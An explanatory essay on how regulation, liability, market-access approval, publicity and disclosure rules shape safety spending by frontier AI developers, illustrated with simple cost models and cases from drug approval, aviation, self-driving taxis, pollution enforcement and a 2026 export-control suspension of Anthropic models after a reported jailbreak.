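# Regulation and public trust as drivers of safety investment by commercial AI developers

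## Why a company would pay for safety

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. These frontier developers still largely decide for themselves how much to invest in safety. Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power a company devotes to making harm from its AI less likely or less severe, including computing power that could have gone into a better product. It also includes the delays a company accepts for that purpose, such as holding back a release for more testing or starting a training run late. The question is whether law and public trust make this investment a commercial necessity, or whether it depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the company.

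Delay is an easily overlooked cost of safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; its maker can't control a stolen copy). Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so a month is a significant part of a model's selling life.

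### Two answers

One answer is that safety will become a condition of doing business in AI, as it has for aircraft and medicines. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. An aircraft maker whose planes crash faces grounded planes, lawsuits from victims' families and the loss of orders to competitors. These companies have to spend on safety to sell their products, whatever their managers think of it. People who expect the same of AI can point to Anthropic's warning to investors, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" on the whole industry.

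The other answer is that developers will keep spending too little on safety. Much of the harm falls on people who can't make the company compensate them, and a developer that slows down to prevent it loses customers to rivals that don't. Anthropic's prospectus also supports this view. Yeni Şafak quotes the company's warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against rivals that accept no such limits. Speaking for himself, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable AI systems, has named commercial pressure as one reason developers push ahead with a technology they believe could cause human extinction, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

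Lawyers draft a prospectus partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so neither warning is evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety. But both warnings can be true of the same company. They describe opposing pressures, and the combined effect on spending depends on how strong each one is.

### Whose harm it is, and how large

A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can complain, cancel or sue. Third-party harm affects people who are neither the company nor its customers, and they have fewer ways to put pressure on the company. One example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the person depicted psychologically and socially even though they were never a party to the sale. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company says little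 in the filing about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is more or less meant to inform investors, so it covers harm to outsiders only so far as that harm affects shareholders.

The scale of the harm matters as much. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice to a customer asking about a cancellation. Everyday failures like this happen often, people notice them, and the company can afford to fix them. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm so large that no company could pay for it, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a much higher threshold, reserving the word "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. The lower threshold is more relevant to a company's budget, because the company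 would be bankrupt long before the harm reached hundreds of millions of people, and a larger disaster would cost it nothing more.

### What makes companies careful, and when it stops working

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply the standard account of product safety to AI. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They argue that companies in most industries make safe products because of market forces, liability law and regulation, and that each of these depends on conditions AI may not meet.

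Market forces encourage safety only when buyers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Such buyers will pay less for the dangerous product or refuse it, and a company that hopes to deal with them for years will want to protect its reputation. But few buyers can judge the safety of a neural network, just as few passengers can judge aviation software. Buyers can wait and watch for accidents, which works tolerably for products that fail often and do little harm when they fail, but poorly for failures that nobody can reverse. The developer may not know how safe its system is either, and an overconfident company can spend too little on safety without intending to.

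Liability law lets injured people sue a company for damages, including third parties whom market incentives don't protect. It works only if a court can identify who caused the harm and that party has the money to pay. If AI systems slowly erode people's trust in what they read online, a court will struggle to decide which developer owes damages, how much, and to whom. Future generations cannot sue. Where the harm exceeds what a company or its insurer can pay, Askell and colleagues expect the company to give the worst outcomes too little weight.

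Regulation can force companies to spend on safety where neither customers nor courts do, provided the regulator understands the technology well enough to know what to require. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the European Union's 2021 proposal for its AI Act, which ran to over 100 pages without using the words "large language model" or "generative". AI companies can also move between countries fairly easily, which tempts governments to compete for them with lenient rules.

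Drug makers also gain from being first to market, yet this competition has not reduced safety in their industry to a minimum. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability, the market and self-regulation (safety rules that an industry or company sets and enforces itself) together make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. The drug industry is the best precedent for the first answer. AI developers might behave worse than drug makers, however, because in 2019 there were hardly any laws aimed at AI.

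Competition turns weak incentives into a collective action problem, because each developer might prefer that all of them be careful but doesn't want to be careful alone. A rule that binds everyone would solve this, so a company may have selfish reasons to want regulation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as the work of a company that will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

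Researchers disagree about whether regulation should act before or after harm occurs. Bryan and Teodoridis prefer liability after the fact, except for specific harms that a regulator can foresee and prevent, because early rules can commit a technology to the wrong path. Their example is nuclear power. By 1962 the American regulator accepted only applications for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on a design that even contemporaries did not think was the safest. Askell and colleagues give more weight to measures taken in advance if progress comes in sudden leaps, since a company that could get years ahead of its rivals has little to fear from customers or courts. Liability seems better suited to everyday failures, but after a catastrophe it may be impossible to collect damages.

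### The arithmetic of spending too little

A small model, of the kind economists use for accidents, shows how much the missing costs matter. A company chooses its safety spending s to make this sum as small as possible:

s + p(s)·b·H

Here p(s) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H is the total harm the accident would do to everyone. The share of harm borne, b, is the fraction of H that falls on the company. For society as a whole, b is 1, because somebody bears every dollar of harm.

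The calculation includes only money, and Askell and colleagues also assume for most of their argument that companies care only about profit. They call this a kind of worst case and do not believe it themselves. Some companies have legal room to consider more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects.

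To get numbers out of the model, suppose that spending lowers the risk along the curve p(s) = p₀·e^(−s/k), where p₀ is the risk with no spending at all and k measures how expensive it is to reduce. The company should stop at the point where the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected cost, which means (p₀·b·H/k)·e^(−s/k) = 1. Solving for s gives

s* = k·ln(p₀·b·H/k)

as long as p₀·b·H is larger than k. Otherwise the best choice is to spend nothing. The figures below take p₀ as 10 percent, H as $10 billion and k as $50 million. They are purely illustrative; nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

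| Share of harm borne (b) | Safety spending | Risk that remains | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the social optimum) | about $150 million | 0.5% | $50 million |
| 0.5 | about $115 million | 1% | $100 million |
| 0.1 | about $35 million | 5% | $500 million |
| 0.05 | nothing | 10% | $1 billion |

The company that bears a tenth of the harm is acting in its own interest. It saves about $115 million compared with the social optimum, while expected harm rises by $450 million. Most of the damage comes when the company's share is very small, and a company that bears half of the harm does nearly as well as one that bears all of it, so the law does not have to be perfect.

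Underestimating the risk has the same effect on a company's safety spending as bearing less of the harm, because p₀ and b enter the formula only as a product. A company that bears all the harm but underestimates its risk tenfold would spend $35 million and believe it had cut the risk to 0.5 percent, when the actual risk would be 5 percent.

Liability does not fully deter a company that cannot pay the damages a court could award. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the accident would cost $1 trillion and the company can lose at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, society would want it to spend about $380 million on safety, which would cut the risk to 0.005 percent. The company still spends only $150 million, even if the courts hold it liable for all the damage, because it would never pay the last $990 billion. That leaves a risk of 0.5 percent, or $5 billion in expected harm.

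### What law, courts and customers change

Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity raise b. The effect of a fine depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability that a regulator or court imposes it. A $2 billion fine that a company has an even chance of escaping adds $1 billion to the company's expected cost of an accident. In the example, this raises b from 0.1 to 0.2, and the company spends another $35 million on safety and halves its risk. Bad publicity adds a reputational penalty, which is the loss of company value after misconduct beyond fines, damages and repair costs. The company bears all of these costs only after the harm has happened, and they are limited to what it can pay. It is also not obvious that b should be as high as possible. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that inventors collect only part of the benefit of a breakthrough, so a company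 that must pay for all the harm may build too little.

Customers and competitors influence safety spending through its effect on sales. If every dollar spent on safety brings in 50 cents of extra sales, because buyers prefer a safer model or because the same work makes the model more useful, the company that bears a tenth of the harm doubles its safety spending to about $70 million. Bryan and Teodoridis think the second reason is quite possible, since companies competing to sell coding assistants may produce more controllable AI as a by-product. If every safety dollar instead costs the company another dollar in sales lost to faster competitors, it spends nothing on safety. Much of the disagreement between the two answers is about whether safety spending raises or lowers sales, which only evidence on what customers pay for and how developers race can settle.

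Tsoy presents a fuller model in which one developer sells access to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the developer gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate, so it may invest less than the firms would jointly be willing to pay for. Competition has the opposite effect on the firms, which invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Fines, subsidies and binding minimum standards all raise total safety investment in this model. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak safety rules backfired, and Tsoy attributes that result to simpler assumptions about costs and bargaining. However, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes, so the encouraging results apply to failures that were already easier to deter.

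A legal minimum for safety spending, s, sets a floor that applies whatever share of the harm the company bears. Governments can attach it to market access, the legal permission to sell a product in a country or region. Suppose the law requires $150 million of safety work before the company that bears a twentieth of the harm, and would otherwise spend nothing, may sell its product. The work saves the company about $48 million in expected accident costs, so complying leaves it about $100 million worse off. It will comply in markets where it expects to earn more than that and stay out of the others. Because it must spend the money before its first sale, it can't use bankruptcy to avoid the expense. The regulator must know which work to require and check that the $150 million has lowered the risk.

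## Permission to sell and the power to withdraw it

A fine costs a company part of what it earned from a dangerous product. A rule that forbids sales until the company has done the required safety work puts all of the product's earnings at stake. Even a company that bears almost none of the harm will therefore do the work if the market is worth more to it than the work costs.

Requiring permission also shifts the burden of proof to the company. A regulator usually has to prove that a company did something wrong before fining it, but a company that needs permission to sell has to prove that its product is good enough, and it earns nothing from the product until it does. This matters for AI because, as Askell and colleagues point out, even the developer may not know how safe its system is.

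A government can also allow a product to be sold and keep the power to ban it later. This threat works more like a fine, because the company loses money only if something goes wrong and the regulator acts, but the company could lose its whole business. In the earlier example, a company that bears a twentieth of a $10 billion harm spends nothing on safety. If an accident would also cost it $2 billion in profit from banned sales, it does best to spend about $80 million, which cuts the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent.

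### How the rule works for medicines

From 1938, American drug makers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine was safe. They could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or 180 if it asked for more time. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in Europe were taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, thought the safety evidence was too thin and kept asking for more. In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. It harmed some 10,000 children worldwide, but only a few in the US, where it never went on sale. The US cases arose partly because Richardson-Merrell had given the pills to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called a trial, at a time when the law barely regulated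 tests on patients.

Congress closed these gaps in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. A maker can no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA has not objected. It must notify the FDA before testing a drug on people and must generally get their consent. It must also prove with well-controlled studies that the drug works, which the 1938 law had not required. After sales begin, the maker must report side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective.

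A drug maker starts with laboratory and animal studies, then usually runs three rounds of human trials. The first is small and tests which doses are safe, the second tests whether the drug has an effect in patients, and the third, often with thousands of patients, measures benefits and side effects well enough for a decision. FDA scientists examine the data themselves and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The company can recover its costs only if the drug is approved, so it also has a reason to abandon bad drugs early.

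The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had left patients worse off. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient was new to the market. About 40 a year reached American patients in the decade or so before 1962, and about 16 a year in the eight years after. Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole decline and found little evidence that they had kept out useless drugs. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on medicines.

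Critics replied that the number of new drugs had already started falling before 1962, and that other countries saw a decline too. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that drug research had become less productive in both the US and Britain. But the decline was steeper in the US, and they attributed a substantial part of the American decline to regulation. Another reply is that Peltzman counted every missing drug as a loss. The FDA later reviewed the products it had allowed between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 ineffective, so some of the drugs that never appeared probably would not have helped patients.

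Both sides accept that the amendments made drug companies spend more and wait longer before selling a drug, which is what people who want similar rules for AI hope to achieve. The two sides disagree about how many good drugs patients lost as a result.

### When regulators take permission away

An aircraft maker needs the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design, but the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. For the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing had a commercial reason to play the software down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training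 to fly the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the FAA kept it grounded until November 2020. By January 2020 Boeing expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion, compared with a criminal penalty of $244 million in the settlement.

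Losing permission therefore cost Boeing more than 70 times as much as the criminal penalty, but the threat of losing it had not made the plane safe. Boeing needed the FAA's approval, and as long as the FAA depended on Boeing for information, hiding a problem was a cheaper way to get approval than fixing it. The FAA was also slow to use its power. Grounding a plane hurts airlines and passengers as well as the maker. A company that expects its regulator to hesitate has less reason to fear a ban.

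California's regulators acted faster against Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that belonged to General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise at first showed officials only video that ended before the dragging.

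Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country within days, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the taxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The fines over the accident came to only about $2 million. GM attributed its exit to the cost of expanding and to growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason. But the suspension had taken Cruise's cars off the road while a competitor was adding customers.

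That competitor was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo ran driverless taxis in the same city under the same regulators and kept its permits. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. The comparison shows that a regulator can shut down one company without shutting down its industry, leaving the customers to companies that still have permission. It can't show that the permit system made Waymo careful, since Waymo had started years earlier and had a rich parent company of its own.

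### The European Union's power over AI models

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, developers can sell a general-purpose model without the kind of advance approval that drug makers need for a new drug. Developers of the most capable models must still assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to require a developer to restrict access to a model, take it off the market or recall it.

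The Commission can ask for documents and test the model itself. If the tests raise serious concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can make the developer's own commitments legally binding. A developer that ignores a restriction risks a fine. The Commission does not appear to have restricted any frontier model so far. The power to do so may still influence developers, because the EU is a large market. But until the Commission uses that power, developers can only guess how much evidence it would want before acting.

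### How Anthropic lost and regained permission

The US has no general law requiring developers to get approval before they release a model, but in June 2026 the government still forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter on 12 June that required US permission before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so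 it switched both models off for everyone, as the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This was the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. When Anthropic tested other models, including several weaker ones of its own, all of them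 could produce the same exploit code.

Anthropic still changed the product. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes Fable 5 less useful to paying customers. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models that matter for national security, staff to help with the testing, and significant computing power for government tests and research.

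The Commerce Department restored permission in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

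Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout, so the company lost only part of its income. But most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, and 19 days is about a tenth of that time. To get permission back, it committed staff and computing power that it could have used to build better products. The order can't explain the earlier increase in safeguards staff, though, because Anthropic had doubled their number in the month before the launch by moving people from other teams.

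It is less clear how much safer the public became. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier blocks something attackers could get from other models, while programmers get more refusals. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. According to the company, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which makes the official case hard for outsiders to check.

A drug maker knows years in advance what kind of evidence it will have to produce, but Anthropic had no published standard to plan for. It learned on a Friday evening that one jailbreak was enough to make it lose access to the market. A company in this position may spend as much effort on staying on good terms with officials as on safety. Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what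 attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. If governments adopted something like this, developers would at least know which failures could stop their sales.

Officials also influenced who could buy. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as Reuters reported. OpenAI did not want this access process to become the long-term default, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland report legal doubts about whether the government can use export controls this way. Export controls are also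 an odd tool for safety, because they restrict access by foreigners when Americans can misuse a model too.

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but not to the government having such power. Days before the order, it had called for a way to block models that pose catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Its statement of 12 June again supported a power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. Proposals from November 2026 for a power to block training or release include *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a revised federal FRONTIER Act, and plans in California. Blocking training would mean acting earlier than the government did in June, when Anthropic was already selling the models.

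### Why approval alone may not be enough

A rule about sales leaves the developer free to choose what to build. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies this choice with an economic model in which a developer decides how novel to make its system. A more novel system is more useful to buyers, but it costs more to develop, and the harm it might do to everyone else is more uncertain. The developer collects the whole benefit through the price it charges, but suffers the harm only as one more member of the public. With N households, its share of the harm is b = 1/(N + 1).

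Suppose a trial on a small group reveals the total harm, H, that a full release would do, and let B be the total benefit. Without regulation, the developer releases the system whenever b·H is no larger than B. Release is worthwhile for society only if H itself is no larger than B, so the regulator makes that the condition for approval. This stops every system that would do more harm than good, but the developer still builds a more novel system than would be best for society.

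A simplified example with invented figures shows why. One design brings $100 million in benefits and does $10 million in harm. A more novel design brings $130 million in benefits and does $60 million in harm. Both do more good than harm, so both would pass.

| Design | Benefit | Harm | Net gain to society | Gain to a developer that bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million | $99 million |
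| Novel | $130 million | $60 million | $70 million | $124 million |

The developer builds the novel design, although society would be $20 million better off with the familiar one. The regulator approves it because it can only accept or reject what the developer submits, and the novel design is still better for society than nothing. In the full model, the developer chooses a design before it knows the harm, but the reasoning is the same. The approval requirement prevents the worst outcomes, but the developer ignores most of the harm in the outcomes that remain.

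A developer that had to pay for all the harm would choose the familiar design, since it would gain $90 million from that design and only $70 million from the other. Liability alone falls short when the developer can't pay for the worst outcomes, but Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing largely solves this problem. Testing reveals any system whose harm exceeds its revenue, and the developer withdraws it because selling it would bring no profit. Every other system earns enough to pay for its harm in full. Liability and testing together come close to the best outcome for society, apart from some time lost on testing systems that were safe enough to release at once.

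In a rewritten version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about approval. They now assume that the system already exists, so the developer no longer chooses how novel to make it. The regulator decides how many people may take part in a trial and then whether the developer may sell to everyone. These two decisions are enough to produce the best outcome for society, even if the developer could never pay for the harm. The paper gives pilot programmes for self-driving cars as an existing example.

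Charging the developer for harm afterwards works less well in the 2025 version, because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. A developer convinced that its system is harmless doesn't expect to be charged, so the charge doesn't deter it. The regulator can't correct for this with a higher charge, because it doesn't know how optimistic the developer is. Approval avoids this problem because it relies on the regulator's estimate of the harm.

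The two results are compatible because approval corrects only the decisions that the regulator takes over and does not change the developer's earlier ones. Frontier developers choose what to train, so the earlier version seems closer to their situation, although they may well be too optimistic as well. A power to block training resembles a legal limit on novelty. In the earlier version, such a limit is enough if nobody can test a system before releasing it. If testing is possible, the limit is not enough on its own, because the developer still tests too little and keeps selling some systems that do more harm than good. A government would probably need power over both training and release, or would have to combine testing with liability.

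Both versions assume that the regulator can judge the harm from the test results. The FAA struggled to do this for a plane when the maker controlled the information, and Guerreiro and colleagues expect that AI regulators would need large public investments in computing power and expertise. Both versions also assume that the harm stops when the developer withdraws the system. This is a fair assumption for a chatbot that runs only on the company's own computers, but it fails if someone has stolen the model's weights, because an order to the developer would not stop the thief from using the copy. The danger of such theft led Anthropic to delay a training run.

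## Fines, inspections and compulsory disclosure

Most companies can sell their products without asking a regulator first. The government sets rules, checks some of the companies and punishes those it catches breaking them. A company may therefore find it cheaper to break a rule than to follow it.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a factory can save $1 million by not fitting a filter. A 10 percent chance of a $20 million fine is an expected penalty of $2 million, so the factory fits the filter. If the fine is only $5 million, the expected penalty is $500,000 and the factory does not fit it.

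A 1 percent chance of a $200 million fine would deter a company just as well as a 10 percent chance of a $20 million fine. Inspectors cost the government money, while a larger fine costs it almost nothing, so it could save money by raising fines and employing fewer inspectors. This works only up to a point, because laws usually cap fines and no company can pay more than it owns. Courts may also hesitate to ruin one company for something that many others got away with. Once fines reach their limit, the government can deter more violations only by catching more of them.

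Getting caught costs a company more than the fine. Suppose a violation would lead to a $10 million fine, $30 million in compulsory repairs and $10 million in lost sales, and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The expected cost is $5 million. Doubling the fine raises this to $6 million, but doubling the chance of detection raises it to $10 million. Repairs can be much more expensive than fines. In the 2011 fiscal year, enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forced companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control and pay $168 million in fines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*.

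### What inspections achieve

*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed research on American pollution rules, most of it about the EPA and state agencies. It found that inspections and penalties reduced later violations, both at the plants that received them and at plants that didn't. Emissions also fell, so the companies were doing more than improving their paperwork. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants cut their air emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection.

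A fine's effect on other plants seems to depend on the regulator's reputation. In a 2005 study of water pollution from pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that an additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, apparently because other mills learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect.

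Research on workplace safety gives less support to the idea that punishing one company deters the rest. A review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited-to-mixed evidence that the threat of an inspection does, according to ISHN's *Study* (2015). Even penalties can have a modest effect. In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Scholz and Gray used data on American plants from 1979 to 1985 to predict that 10 percent more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2 percent. They also found that the chance of a penalty and its size had different effects, which Becker's model doesn't explain because it simply multiplies the two.

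One possible reason for the difference is that paper mills are few and large, so their managers hear about a fine at another mill. The American workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), shares responsibility with state agencies for about 8 million workplaces, and in 2016 they inspected less than 1 percent of them. Most managers may never hear of a penalty elsewhere. Frontier AI developers are more like the paper mills, since there are only a handful and they would all hear about a fine for one of them. However, regulators cannot measure the risk from an AI model the way they can measure what a mill discharges.

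*Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a later review that Shimshack co-wrote, concludes that deterrence is important but doesn't explain everything polluters do. Gray and Shimshack's evidence includes plants that were already within the legal limits but still cut their emissions after a fine elsewhere. Some may have wanted a larger margin for error.

### When the public finds out

OSHA accidentally created a good test of the effects of publicity in 2009, when most of its regional offices began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines but didn't announce the cutoff. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that it was far more likely to be in the news.

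*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure how other employers responded. Johnson's 2017 draft gives the details. A press release about a workplace's penalty led to 1.7 fewer violations at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a drop of 73 percent. Serious accidents also fell. Earlier research had found that inspecting a workplace reduces its own later violations by 28 to 48 percent, a smaller effect than that of a press release about a neighbour.

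Johnson's published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The draft put the number at 40 or more, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, but a press release is much cheaper than the inspections under either figure.

The improvement occurred only where labour unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that workers need enough bargaining power to use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers, according to Johnson's 2022 slides. Publicity seems to work only when it reaches people who can penalize the company.

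AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but they are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so they may have similar power over their employers. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson noted that workers at companies such as Google use social media to publicise bad practices. However, his study covers hazards to the workers themselves, and employees may fight less hard over harm to strangers.

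Compulsory disclosure brings publicity to every company, including those that have broken no rule. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, but not to reduce those amounts. The EPA first published the figures in 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory.

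James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4 million in stock-market value on the day the figures came out. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later reduced their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade.

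Some of this decline was only in the reports. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount of it, and Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts could come from factories that had dropped below that threshold. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with data from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large reductions that companies had claimed.

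The inventory shows that disclosure can change how companies behave without a fine for the harm itself. But the inventory gave investors and neighbours figures they could compare across factories, and researchers could check some of those figures against measurements of air pollution. A description of how an AI developer manages risk is much harder to compare or check.

### Complying by leaving

A company can also comply with a rule by withdrawing its product. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by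 47 percent.

The apps that disappeared mostly had few users. Their developers already knew how little the apps earned and decided that compliance wasn't worth the expense. The fall in new apps was probably a bigger loss, because nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by almost the same proportion as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that having fewer new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third, without counting the value of better privacy.

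The apps that remained asked for less of users' private information, but this trend had started before the law. The GDPR's effect is also hard to isolate because it applies to any app with European users, which leaves few unaffected apps for comparison. New apps became rarer in Apple's store too, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the whole decline. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

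A frontier developer that earns billions of dollars in Europe has much more to lose by leaving than the maker of a little-used app, so it is more likely to hold back a product than to leave. In 2024 Meta said it would not release an image-processing version of its Llama model in the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. A decision like this protects the company from fines without making the model safer for users elsewhere.

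### What the law requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks to society if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on sale. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict sales, and it can fine a developer for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, which makes it riskier to hide a problem.

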